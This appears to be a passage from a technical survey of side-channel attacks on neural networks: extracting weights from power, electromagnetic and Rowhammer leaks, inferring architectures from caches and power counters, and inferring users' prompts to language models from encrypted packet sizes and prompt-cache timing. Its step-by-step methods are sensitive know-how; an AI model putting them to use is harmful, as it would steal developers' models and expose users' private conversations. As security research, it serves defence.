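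The random networks could also make the attack look weaker than it was. In noise-free tests, extraction from them failed completely from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, because the numbers passing through them either grew too large to store or shrank towards zero. The attack got much deeper into a trained network.

An exact match is a strict standard, since a weight that is wrong only in its last bit counts as a failure. But the noisy attack didn't produce a good approximate copy either. Qaiss and colleagues report that extracting the whole network would fail even with considerably less noise than they had estimated. For the small eight-layer network, noise with a standard deviation of 4 raised the number of traces needed from about 5,000 to about 200,000. With a standard deviation of 16, 800,000 traces were not enough.

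These results cover only 16-bit floating-point numbers, and Qaiss and colleagues say that networks using whole numbers, as many models on phones do, may be easier to attack. The noise estimate comes from *BarraCUDA*, whereas *Kraken* got much more information out of each trace. However, the simulation skipped the work of collecting and aligning millions of traces. According to Qaiss and colleagues, nobody has yet extracted every layer of a realistic trained network from an edge device.

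### Combining emissions with queries

An attacker can also use emissions to find the points where a network's ReLU units switch on or off, which is simpler than reading weights. The query-based extraction described earlier depends on finding these points, but a device that returns only labels hides them.

In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues used electromagnetic emissions to find the points where a hidden unit switches between active and inactive. The attacker only needs to tell whether two inputs leave the unit in the same state.

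The unit in the earlier example computes 2a − b − 1. It is inactive for the input (0, 0), where the total is −1, and active for (1, 0), where it is 1. By repeatedly testing the midpoint between an active and an inactive input, the attacker finds that the unit switches at (0.5, 0). A second search, between (1, 0) and (1, 2), finds another switching point at (1, 1). The only straight line through both points is 2a − b = 1, which gives the ratios between the weights and the constant. Twenty rounds of halving locate a switching point to within a millionth of the distance searched. A unit with more inputs requires one switching point per input.

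As before, the line leaves the sign unknown. Coqueret and colleagues recovered the sign from electromagnetic emissions, without more queries. They believe they were the first to do this with a model that returns only labels.

They tested the measurements on 12 neurons of a network running on X-Cube-AI, software for putting neural networks on microcontrollers. X-Cube-AI's ReLU code takes the same time for every input to prevent timing attacks, but the emissions still depended on the neuron's state. When one trace was unclear, the attacker could repeat the same input and take a majority vote.

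This approach avoids CPA's hardest task, which is using the size of a weak signal to distinguish almost identical weights. It can also show a label-only attacker which hidden unit has switched, something even a full list of scores doesn't show directly. But the attacker needs the device and control over its inputs. Qaiss and colleagues note that query-based extraction generally relies on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and has worked only on fairly small or simple networks. They credit Coqueret and colleagues with extending it beyond fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all of the previous layer's outputs.

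### Private text from a language model

Emissions also carry information about the user's data. In the 2021 survey, the attackers who recovered inputs already knew the network's architecture and weights. Anyone can get both for a public model by downloading it.

People may run a language model locally to keep medical or legal questions off other people's servers. Alhalawani and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on a Raspberry Pi 5. In their scenario, the attacker has a probe close to the processor but no access to the software or the network connection.

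The attack targets the model's final layer, which scores 128,256 possible next tokens by multiplying a list h of 2,048 internal numbers by a table W:

scores = W · h

This calculation is long and regular, which makes it a good target. Alhalawani and colleagues collected about 2,400 traces for each of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression". They turned each trace into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and trained an image classifier to recognise the word. The classifier was right 97.2% of the time. Classifiers that used the raw traces were right only 5% to 7% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. An attacker with 250 training traces per word would still be right 89% of the time.

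This classifier assigns every trace to one of its 50 words, including traces of words that were not in its training data. Its confidence scores tended to be higher for new medical words than for other new words, so the scores alone could suggest that a conversation was about health.

A more general version of the attack estimates h from the trace and multiplies it by the public table W to rank every token in the vocabulary. For the 50 words in the training data, it ranked the right token first 94.3% of the time. For words left out of training, the best version ranked the right token in the top 100 in 67% of cases but in the top five in 0.0%, so an eavesdropper could often learn what kind of word the model had produced, but not which one.

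The internal numbers also depend on the user's prompt, so Alhalawani and colleagues trained another network to turn h back into a prompt. They generated about 2.5 million training examples by running the public model, without any measurements. The network recovered the sensitive word in 88.7% of 1,024 prompts. These prompts all asked the model to repeat "hello" and one other word, so the only secret was the word the model was about to output. The test therefore shows little about how well the attack would recover an ordinary question.

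The researchers also made the attack easier by fixing the processor's speed and using a hardware signal to mark the start of the last calculation, although they argue that an attacker could find that point by matching patterns. They drew the training and test traces from one collection, so the accuracy figures may not hold on another day or another board.

Even so, the attack requires less access to the victim's device than weight extraction does. The attacker can do most of the measuring beforehand on their own Raspberry Pi, and then needs only one trace for each word the victim's model produces. Extracting weights from a GPU with CPA takes thousands to millions of traces from the victim's device, with inputs the attacker knows.

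## What do shared hardware and network traffic reveal?

Programs on the same computer share its memory and parts of its processor, so an attacker can sometimes use one program to infer what another is doing, without attaching a probe to the hardware. An attacker who rents space on a cloud server may share it with someone else's model. Anyone who carries a chat service's internet traffic can see the size and timing of its encrypted messages.

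| What leaks | Signal | Where the attacker is |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Cache use, memory addresses, power counters | Usually on the same machine |
| Weights | Data on the wires to a graphics card, disturbed memory, power counters | On the same machine, or in possession of it |
| Users' inputs and outputs | Cache use, packet sizes, response times | On the same machine, on the network, or using the same service |

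### Layer sizes from cache use

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds a processor's recently used data and instructions. Programs on the same chip share part of it. An attacker can clear a piece of shared code from the cache, wait, and time how long it takes to load again. A fast load means the victim's program used the code in the meantime. If the attacker's and victim's programs share no code, the attacker can fill part of the cache with their own data and check later whether the victim's program has pushed it out.

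In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) used these techniques to work out the architectures of image classifiers. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and the software splits each matrix into blocks that fit in the cache. The block size is public or easy to find, so an attacker who counts the blocks learns the size of the matrix. If each block has 100 rows and the victim works through ten blocks, the matrix has about 1,000 rows.

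The matrix sizes then give the layer sizes. In a convolutional layer, the input matrix has C × R² rows, where C is the number of channels from the previous layer and R is the filter width. If C is 64 and the matrix has 576 rows, the filter is √(576/64) = 3 pixels wide.

Sometimes the cache reveals only a range for a dimension of a layer. For one layer of ResNet-50, Yan and colleagues found a range of 68 to 384. Their measurement of the previous layer showed that the dimension had to be 118 times a square number, and the only such number in that range is 118 itself. Unusually long pauses between multiplications showed where the network combined the outputs of two earlier layers.

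The table shows how many architectures remained possible with two common matrix libraries, OpenBLAS and Intel's MKL.

| Network | Without the cache | With the cache, OpenBLAS | With the cache, MKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Over 10³⁵ | 16 | 64 |
| ResNet-50 | Over 10⁴⁶ | 512 | 6,144 |

An attacker would have to train each candidate for hours or days to see whether it matched, so they could test 16 candidates but not 10³⁵. The larger figures are for an attacker who already knows the number and types of layers.

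Yan and colleagues ran the attacker and the victim under one operating system on a four-core workstation. In a cloud, the attacker would first have to get a program onto the victim's chip. The attack applies only to models that run on ordinary processors. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a similar attack on shared graphics processors, *Leaky DNN*, which recovered layer sizes from delays when the processor switched between programs.

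Mohammadi and colleagues also credit *Cache Telepathy* with recovering parameters, but Yan and colleagues claim to recover only the architecture. The attack counts blocks, and their number doesn't depend on the weights they contain.

Memory traffic leaks sizes in a similar way. A layer writes its outputs to memory and the next layer reads them back, so the number of addresses shows how much data passes between them. Encrypting the data doesn't hide the addresses. Yan and colleagues cite an attack by Hua and colleagues that recovered architectures from the type and address of each memory access. The attacker had to see all of this traffic, which requires much deeper access to the hardware than sharing a cache.

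### Architectures from power counters

Modern Intel and AMD processors estimate their own energy use and report it to software, so an attacker doesn't need a probe to measure it. After researchers showed that these readings leak secrets, Linux restricted them to administrators. Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) found in *DeepTheft* that programs in Docker containers could still read them. Containers isolate programs from one another, and cloud companies use them to run different customers' software on the same machine.

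The attacker in *DeepTheft* uses one container to read the processor's energy counter while a model runs in another. The counter gives only about 1,000 readings per second, far fewer than an electromagnetic probe, and a person cannot see the boundaries between layers in the readings. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures to label each reading with a type of layer. Other networks then estimated each layer's settings.

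The number of filters in a layer was hard to estimate directly because it can take so many values. The researchers instead used the energy trace to estimate total computation, which rises in proportion to the number of filters. They could then solve for that number once they knew the layer's other sizes. They rounded the result to the nearest power of two, so they would get 128 for a layer with 96 filters.

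The attack was tested on 1,152 architectures that were not in the training data, using one trace at a time. The recovered sequence of layers was 99.75% accurate, measured by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct it. The test architectures came from the same families as the training ones, mostly variants of ResNet and random networks, so this result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on an unfamiliar design. The target model also processed 64 to 256 images at a time, which gave the slow counter longer to record each layer.

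Accuracy fell to 59.83% on a different Intel processor, then rose to 97.55% after the researchers added traces of 100 architectures from that processor. An attacker therefore needs to know which processor the victim uses and get access to a similar one, which is easy if a cloud company rents it out.

Docker's security team acknowledged the problem and planned a fix for September 2023. But the same method was 99.04% accurate when it used the processor's clock speed, which ordinary programs on a Linux server could read without special permission. Graphics cards also report their power use. The 2025 survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* cites work by Arefin and Serwadda that used Nvidia's standard monitoring tool to classify image classifiers by architecture.

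Power counters can also help reveal weights. The same survey describes an attack on a model inside Intel SGX, a trusted execution environment. The attacker used power readings to find out which ReLU units were active, then calculated the model's parameters from those patterns. This resembles the extraction method in the previous section, except that the attacker reads a software counter instead of using a probe.

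### Weights from the wires to a graphics card

Before a graphics card can run a model, the main processor must send it the weights over a connection called a PCIe bus. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recorded this traffic with a commercial analyser plugged in between the processor and the card. Their attacker is a customer who has bought a surveillance system or other device with a private model inside and wants to stop paying the licence fee.

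The traffic was not encrypted, but it was hard to read. One image generated millions of packets, of which only 1% to 2% were useful, and many arrived out of order. Nvidia had not published the command format. Zhu and colleagues first ran models they knew, to learn which program on the graphics card corresponded to which type of layer. They could then reconstruct an unknown model in 5 to 17 minutes from the traffic it generated while processing a single image.

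They recovered a digit classifier, a VGG network and a ResNet on three graphics cards. The copies had the same architecture and parameters as the originals, and the same accuracy on 10,000 test images. No power or electromagnetic attack in the previous section recovered networks of this size nearly as completely.

The comparison is unfair, though, because *Hermes Attack* hardly counts as a side-channel attack. The graphics card needs the weights, so they cross the bus, and the attacker only has to decode them rather than infer them from an unintended signal. As a defence, encrypting the bus would hide the weights, but an eavesdropper could still see how much data passed and when. Attacks such as *DeepSniffer*, covered in the next section, infer the architecture from bus activity.

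Zhu and colleagues call their attack black-box because the attacker starts out knowing nothing about the model, but after one recording the attacker has everything needed to compute exact gradients.

### Disturbing memory to read weights or corrupt them

Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Repeatedly accessing one row makes cells in neighbouring rows lose charge, until some of their bits flip. An attacker can cause this effect, called Rowhammer, from an ordinary program that has no permission to read or write the affected rows.

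Attackers can use Rowhammer to read data or to change it. Whether a bit flips depends partly on the data around it, so an attacker can watch for flips in their own memory and infer the bits next to it. *DeepSteal* used this leak to read parts of a model's weights. Attackers can also flip bits in the victim's memory, which changes the model but gives them no information about it.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to corrupt a model this way on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. The attacker and the victim took turns using the card, as cloud customers can. The researchers found only eight bits they could flip in the part of the memory they tested, but flipping one was enough to ruin a model.

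The damage depends on which bit of a weight flips. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten for the remaining digits. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. Flipping the last digit bit instead changes 0.5 only to about 0.5005.

In the tests, flipping the top exponent bit of a weight reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.26% to 0.02%. Flipping mantissa bits had almost no effect. The attacker didn't need to know any of the weights. They moved the victim's model around in memory so that the flip hit a different weight each time, and eight attempts were usually enough to destroy a model's accuracy.

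Corrupting a graphics card's memory can also let an attacker read it. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the card's page tables, which record what part of the memory each program may use. This gave an ordinary program access to all of the card's memory. The researchers read a language model's weights and secret keys from other programs, and reduced the accuracy of image classifiers to 0% by changing the code that ran them. An attacker who can do this on a shared card gets the model's weights directly, without having to reconstruct them from a noisy signal.

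In both attacks, the researchers assumed that error correction was off. Error correction stores extra bits that let the card repair a single flipped bit in a small block of memory and detect two. It slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the *GPUHammer* tests. The *GPUBreach* researchers found it switched off by default at two cloud companies they checked. Nvidia recommended switching it on.

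That advice is no longer enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) accessed the important rows far more often, which raised the number of flips on the A6000 from 16 per gigabyte in *GPUHammer* to about 114,000. With so many flips, several sometimes land in the same block. Two cause an error that the card can't repair, and three can go undetected.

With error correction on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the card unusable until it was reset. The attack also gave an ordinary program the kind of control over memory that *GPUBreach* had used to read weights. The researchers told Nvidia in April 2026, and the company asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

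All of these results come from workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. Many data-centre cards use HBM memory instead. *GPUHammer* found no flips on one such card, the A100, but could not determine whether its memory was more robust or the attack had used the wrong access pattern. The attacks are therefore a more immediate danger to rented workstation cards than to the hardware that runs the largest models.

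### Words and topics from language models

The other leaks on shared machines and networks expose what people ask a model and what it answers. They can seriously harm users but bring the attacker no closer to white-box access. An eavesdropper who learns that someone asked about cancer doesn't learn the model's weights and can't compute gradients. Anyone who can query the model can already collect inputs and outputs, so leaked ones would help to build a surrogate mainly if the attacker couldn't query it, for instance because a company uses it only internally.

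Running a language model on your own computer keeps the conversation off the network, but the processor's cache can still leak it. The model looks up a stored row of numbers for each token in the prompt, and an attacker's program on the same computer can try to tell from the cache which row the model has just read. The model also looks up each token it generates before producing the next one, so its answers can leak as well as the prompt.

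Alhalawani and colleagues cite two attacks that read the cache, as *Cache Telepathy* did. These attacks track which data the model uses, while *Cache Telepathy* counted the blocks it processed. Gao and others, a different team from *DeepTheft*'s, inferred the tokens that a model generated. Adiletta and Sunar recovered up to 40% of English text. In both attacks, the attacker must run a program on the victim's computer, but the program doesn't need permission to read the conversation.

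With a model in the cloud, the eavesdropper can be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. Encryption hides the content of a message but barely changes its length:

size of encrypted message = size of original + a constant

Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model produces it. If each packet contains one token plus a constant 20 bytes of other data, packets of 25, 22 and 27 bytes contain tokens of 5, 2 and 7 characters. Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess sentences that fit such lengths and used it to reconstruct answers.

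In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) took on the easier task of recognising a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets and tested them on versions of the question left out of the training data.

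The score in the table combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%.

| Service and model | Estimated tokens per packet | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen2.5-Plus | 4.4 | 99.1% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 98.6% |
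| Microsoft, GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | 93.4% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 91.2% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 84.0% |
| Amazon, Nova Lite | 2.2 | 71.2% |

Seventeen of the 28 models scored above 97%, and packet sizes alone were enough for most of them. GPT-4o mini leaked more through OpenAI's service than through Microsoft's, so the leak depends on both the model and how a company sends its answers. Putting several tokens in each packet doesn't reliably prevent the leak, as the result for Qwen shows.

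In real traffic, very few conversations are about any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore assumed one target conversation for every 10,000 others, and projected that for 17 models an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision.

This projection rests on very little data. The published figures are consistent with a test set of about 2,340 questions unrelated to the target topic, in which one false alarm corresponds to a rate of about 4.3 per 10,000. At that rate, an eavesdropper who found half of the target conversations would raise 4.3 false alarms for every 0.5 correct ones, a precision of 10.5%. The paper gives that figure for four models, so a single misclassified question can lower the projected precision from 100% to 10.5%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. They also tested only one topic, with single questions rather than long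 conversations. However, their classifiers kept improving with more data, and a government could collect far more than they did.

McDonald and Bar Or began warning companies about the leak in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other companies declined to act or didn't reply. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text to each packet to disguise its length, as Cloudflare had done after the attack by Weiss and colleagues. In a test on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini, this lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, think the remaining leak is probably not a practical risk with current techniques. All the scores in the table date from before the fixes.

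### Other people's prompts from response times

Packet timing remains visible even when packet lengths are disguised. Many services speed up their models by having a smaller model guess the next few tokens and the main model check them, so predictable text arrives faster. McDonald and Bar Or cite work by Carlini and Nasr, who used these variations in speed to distinguish between prompts. They also cite Tianchen Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, who estimated the number of tokens in an answer from the total response time. In a translation service, that number can reveal the language, because some languages need more tokens than others.

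A prompt cache can leak information to an attacker who has no access to the victim's traffic. Services store the results of processing a prompt so they can answer faster when another prompt starts the same way. Some also reuse results for prompts with a similar meaning. If customers share the cache, one can send a guessed prompt and time the response. A fast response suggests that somebody else has recently sent the same text. According to McDonald and Bar Or, Xinyao Zheng and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker served by the same machine as the victim could use this method to infer the content of other people's prompts.

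The attack works best when the attacker already knows most of the prompt. Suppose a clinic's software starts every request with the same sentence and then names one of 50 illnesses. The attacker can try all 50 and see which one gets a fast response. Free text is much harder to guess because it has so many possibilities. The attacker's own guesses also go into the cache, so repeating one soon afterwards would get a fast response even if no one else had sent it.

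## How much does partial knowledge strengthen an attack?

Most of the leaks in the last two sections reveal only part of a model, such as its architecture, its first few layers or some bits of each weight. The attacker can fill in the rest by training a surrogate, then use it to make adversarial examples that may transfer to the target. For evasion, a leak's usefulness depends on how much it improves that transfer.

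### Knowing the architecture

*Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a recovered architecture helps an attacker. The attack is better known as *DeepSniffer*, the title of the version published in 2020. The attacker opens one device and records the traffic between the main processor, the graphics card and the card's memory. Encrypting the data doesn't stop it, because the attack uses only addresses, timing and the amount of data moved.

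A graphics card runs each layer as a series of small programs called kernels, and kernels from different layers can look much alike. A classifier that examined each kernel separately got about 30% of them wrong. Hu and colleagues borrowed a method from speech recognition, where the rest of a sentence helps to identify an unclear word. Neighbouring layers give similar clues, since a fully connected layer, for example, rarely comes straight after a convolutional one. Hu and colleagues trained their recogniser on randomly generated architectures, and the layer sequence it recovered for ResNet-34 needed corrections equal to 4% of its length. Memory addresses then showed how the layers connect, since a layer that reads from where an earlier layer wrote must be using that layer's output.

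The researchers tested the attack on ResNet-18. The architecture they recovered was missing one normalisation layer and had one extra ReLU. They trained surrogates with this architecture and made adversarial examples to fool four of the surrogates at once. For comparison, they did the same with surrogates of other designs. The attacks were targeted, so each had to produce a particular wrong label.

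| Design of the four surrogates | Attacks that fooled ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| A mixture of families | 14.6% |
| VGG networks | 18.1% |
| DenseNet networks | 25.5% |
| Other ResNet networks | 43% |
| The recovered architecture | 75.9% |

Knowing the right family would have helped considerably, and knowing nearly the exact design helped even more. However, ResNet-18 is a public design, so an attacker could have included it among their guesses without opening anything. Recovering the architecture should help more when the developer has designed an unusual one, but this experiment didn't test that.

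The recording was also easier to get than a real one would be, because Hu and colleagues used an Nvidia software tool to imitate a probe on the wires. They did test the effect of noise. Random errors of 30% in the traffic volumes roughly doubled the error rate of the recovered layer sequences, from 8% to 16%.

The architecture may matter less when the attacker already has a good copy of the model's behaviour. In the test by Duddu and colleagues described earlier, extracted copies with the wrong architecture were almost as useful for learning about the training data as copies with the right one. That result may not carry over to evasion attacks, which depend on the surrogate's gradients.

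### Knowing the training data

An attacker who knows only the architecture still needs data to train a surrogate. *DeepSteal* tested an attacker who knew that the target was a ResNet-18 and had 4,096 labelled images, about 8% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The surrogate was 72.68% accurate, compared with 93.16% for the target. The target kept 62.58% accuracy under attack, so most of the adversarial examples failed.

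More data would probably have helped a lot. In the federated learning experiment by Kim and colleagues, an outsider cut the target's accuracy to 2% using a surrogate that differed from the target mainly in its random seed. The two experiments used different networks and attack settings, so the gap between 62.58% and 2% doesn't measure how much the missing data would have helped.

Having the training data doesn't fully make up for lacking the weights. Qaiss and colleagues trained a surrogate on CIFAR-10, the same dataset their target was trained on. Adversarial examples made on the surrogate fooled the target less often than those made on a copy of the target extracted from noise-free power traces. Two networks trained on the same images for the same task can still have different weak points.

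### Knowing the encoder or base model

Many developers start from a public encoder, meaning the layers that turn an input into features, and train only a small final part, called a head. The whole system is then

f(x) = h(e(x))

where the attacker can download the encoder e but doesn't know the head h. They can pick an ordinary image x′ from another class and change x until its features resemble those of x′:

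minimise ‖e(x + δ) − e(x′)‖, changing no input by more than ε

If the features match exactly, any head must give the two images the same output, so the attacker doesn't need to know which head the developer trained.

The three-input classifier from the first section shows how much this weakens the attack. Suppose a public encoder turns the inputs a, b and c into the features 2a − b and c, and the head is secret. The input (1, 1, 1) has the features (1, 1) and a positive label. The attacker knows that (0, 1, 1), with the features (−1, 1), has a negative label. Lowering a by two-thirds and raising b by two-thirds gives (1, 1, 1) the same features as (0, 1, 1), so its label has to flip. This takes an ε of about 0.67, while an attacker who knew the whole model would need just over 0.43. With ε = 0.45, the attacker can move the features only to (−0.35, 1), where the score is 0.15 and the label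 stays positive.

Real encoders produce hundreds of features or more, and an attacker can rarely match them all within the budget. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on how the remaining difference affects the head's output.

The attack also gets harder if the developer retrains part of the encoder. In Huang and Chen's tests on AI models on phones, attacks built using the public parent worked much less often than attacks built using a parent fine-tuned for a similar task.

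A known base model may also leave less to steal, as Horvath and colleagues pointed out. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models, the developer adds the product of two thin tables to a table of public weights W:

W′ = W + B · A

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, B might have 8 columns and A 8 rows. The attacker would then have to find 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768 secret numbers, less than 1% of the about 4.2 million in W. The attack may not get a hundred times easier, though, because developers usually add LoRA tables to many layers, and in the power-analysis simulations described in the section on emissions, extraction difficulty grew more with depth than with size. Horvath and colleagues did not test the idea on a fine-tuned model.

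### Reading weights one bit at a time

*DeepSteal* also gives the attacker some of the bits of the target's weights. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same computer as the target, knows the architecture and has the same 8% of the training images as before, but never sees the target's outputs.

The attack uses Rowhammer, the memory disturbance described in the previous section, to read data rather than corrupt it. A vulnerable memory cell tends to flip only when the cells directly above and below it both hold the opposite value. The attacker stores 0 in a vulnerable cell and 1 in the cell below, gets some of the target's weights placed in the row above, and then repeatedly accesses the two outer rows. If the middle cell flips to 1, the target's bit above it must be 1. If it doesn't flip, that bit is probably 0. Only the attacker's data changes, so the model keeps working normally.

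In the test computer, just 0.017% of the cells were vulnerable. The attacker therefore has to keep moving the weights around so that different bits end up next to those cells. Each round has four steps:

1. Fill the computer's memory, which makes the operating system move the model's weights to disk.
2. Free some chosen blocks of memory next to vulnerable cells.
3. Wait for the model to run. The operating system loads the weights back into the most recently freed blocks, in a predictable order.
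4. Access the rows repeatedly and check which of the attacker's bits have flipped.

The attacker also watches the processor's cache to see which layer the model is computing, and so which weights it is loading. A round takes about four and a half minutes when the attacker focuses on the top bit of each weight, and the last step takes nearly all of that time. After 4,000 rounds, the researchers had recovered the top bits of about 90% of ResNet-18's weights.

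### From bits to a surrogate

The target stores each weight as an 8-bit whole number between −128 and 127. Each bit the attacker learns, starting from the highest, halves the range of possible values. The table shows this for a weight of 83, which is 01010011 in binary.

| Bits the attacker knows | Possible values |
|---|---|
| None | −128 to 127 |
| Top bit | 0 to 127 |
| Top two bits | 64 to 127 |
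| Top three bits | 64 to 95 |
| Bottom bit only | Every odd number from −127 to 127 |
| All eight | 83 |

The top bit of an 8-bit weight gives the sign and rules out 128 values. The second rules out 64 more and the third another 32. The bottom bit on its own also rules out half of the values, but the remaining ones are spread evenly across the range, so the attacker can't tell whether the weight is large or small, positive or negative. The attack therefore uses a bit only if the attacker also has all the bits above it.

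The surrogate learns from the 4,096 images in the usual way, with an extra penalty that pulls each partly known weight towards the middle of its range:

total loss = loss on the images + λ · Σ ‖W − W_mid‖

W holds the weights of one layer, W_mid holds the midpoints of their ranges, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over the layers. If a training step pushes a weight out of its range, the program moves it back to the edge. Weights with all eight bits known stay fixed, and weights whose top bit is unknown can take any value. In a short final stage, the researchers removed the penalty and the limits to let the weights settle.

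Knowing the signs of the weights isn't enough for a deep network, as it was for the linear classifier in the first section, but it leaves the attacker much less to work out from the training images.

### What the bits add

The table shows how the attack on ResNet-18 improved when the surrogate used only top bits. The researchers made the adversarial examples with seven steps of PGD and a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

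| What the attacker has | Days of reading | Surrogate's fidelity | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and 8% of the data | 0 | 73.59% | 62.58% |
| The same, plus top bits from 1,500 rounds | 3.9 | 78.24% | 54.8% |
| The same, plus top bits from 3,000 rounds | 7.8 | 86.97% | 12.49% |
| The same, plus top bits from 4,000 rounds | 10.4 | 90.6% | 2.21% |
| Everything | – | 100% | 0% |

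The gains are uneven. The first 3.9 days of reading lowered the target's accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and the next 3.9 days lowered it by another 42. By the end, the surrogate used only about 11.5% of the bits in the weights, and knowing the rest could have lowered the target's accuracy by only 2.21 points more.

Concentrating on the top bits was a better use of time than giving every bit equal priority. After 7.5 days of reading all bits, the target still had 54.49% accuracy under attack, compared with 12.49% after 7.8 days of concentrating on top bits. Reading all bits for 4,000 rounds took 17.3 days and lowered accuracy to 1.89%, only slightly below the 2.21% reached with top bits.

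The times are probably a little too low. *DeepSteal* gives average durations for each step of a round, which add up to nearly 13 days for 4,000 rounds, rather than 10.4.

### Where the gains are smaller

The ResNet-18 result on CIFAR-10 is close to the best the attack achieved. The last column of the next table shows how much of the gap between the baseline and a white-box attack the leaked bits closed. The baseline attacker has only the architecture and 8% of the data. The first three rows use top bits from 4,000 rounds.

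| Target and task | Baseline | With leaked bits | White-box | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 63.53% | 2.12% | 0% | 97% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 62.58% | 2.21% | 0% | 96% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 62.08% | 26.44% | 4.63% | 62% |
| ResNeXt-50, CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 6.61% | 0% | 85% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 68.28% | 43.5% | 4.32% | 39% |

The VGG-11 in this test has 132 million weights, so an attacker who knew 90% of its bits would still have to work out more than 100 million bits from 4,096 images. Lower bits were more useful here than for ResNet-18, and with all the available bits, the target's accuracy fell to 17.2%.

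Traffic signs gave the weakest result. The researchers attribute this to the larger images, 112 by 112 pixels rather than 32 by 32, which give the surrogate more ways to differ from the target. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing only the image size.

The traffic-sign result also suggests that higher fidelity does not always mean a stronger attack. The traffic-sign surrogate agreed with its target on 98.77% of ordinary images, yet the target classified 43.5% of the adversarial examples correctly. The CIFAR-100 surrogate agreed with its target on only 64.11% of images, but its adversarial examples reduced the target's accuracy to 6.61%. This is probably because traffic signs are easy to recognise. Two models that are both right about 99% of the time will nearly always agree, even if they rely on different details of the sign. Fidelity is therefore more useful for comparing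 surrogates for the same target than for comparing different tasks.

The experiment has other limits. The test computer had DDR3 memory and a processor from 2013, and the attacker had to run a program on the same processor core as the target. The Rowhammer attacks on graphics cards in the previous section worked on much newer memory, but they don't show how fast this reading method would be on that memory. The targets were small image classifiers with no defence, and a white-box attack could fool them almost every time.

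The baseline may make the leaked bits look more valuable than they are. *DeepSteal* also compares its attack with MixMatch, which combines several techniques for learning from a small labelled dataset. On another network, Wide-ResNet-28, MixMatch produced a surrogate with 93.9% fidelity without any leaked bits, compared with 91.82% for the attack that used them. The comparison doesn't cover how well MixMatch's adversarial examples transferred. If they transferred well, an attacker could get much of the benefit through better training, without days of reading memory. An attacker could also combine the two methods.

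### Recovering only the first layers

The attacker in *DeepSteal* learns a little about nearly every weight. Power analysis instead tends to recover the first layers almost completely and nothing reliable after them. An attacker can tell where the recovery fails, because the best guess for each weight stops standing out from the other guesses. Qaiss and colleagues tested how much those first layers help an attacker.

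They kept the layers recovered before that point, gave the remaining layers random weights and trained this surrogate on labelled CIFAR-10 images. They then looked for the smallest training set that brought the surrogate within 1.1 percentage points of the target's accuracy. They made adversarial examples on these surrogates with 75 steps of PGD and a budget of 5/255, and took the median success rate of three separately trained surrogates in each case.

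The experiment covered all three networks, which had 8, 11 and 21 layers. The more layers the attacker had recovered, the less training data the surrogate needed and the more often its adversarial examples fooled the target. With fewer recovered layers, the success rate dropped towards that of a surrogate trained from scratch.

All of these surrogates were about as accurate as the target, so greater accuracy can't explain why attacks built on some of them transferred better. The early layers turn pixels into the features that all the later layers depend on. A surrogate that shares the target's early layers probably responds to small changes in an image much as the target does, even if its later layers are different.

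The result is also relevant to models built from public ones, because an attacker can download any early layers that were left unchanged instead of recovering them.

But the recovered layers came from simulated traces without noise. With realistic noise, the same kind of attack could not fully recover even the first layer. The experiment measures how much a recovered layer helps an attacker who already has one.

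### Why the share of weights is a poor guide

An attacker can have many of a network's layers but few of its weights. In the eight-layer network that Qaiss and colleagues attacked, the first four layers contain about 65,000 of the 550,000 weights, or 12%, while one fully connected layer near the end contains 48%. Recovering the first four layers would give an attacker shared features to build on. An attacker who obtained only the large layer would have four times as many weights but could not calculate that layer's inputs.

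Some weights have no effect on a model's output, so an attacker can match the model's accuracy without recovering them. In VGG-11, part of a fully connected layer received inputs that were always zero. Power analysis couldn't recover the weights that multiply those inputs, because they never change the running sum. The copy still matched the original's accuracy of 92.78%.

Other weights have a large effect even though they are few. The sign error described earlier ruined one class in some copies of the eight-layer network, but it affected only that class's 128 weights in the last layer, or 0.02% of the total.

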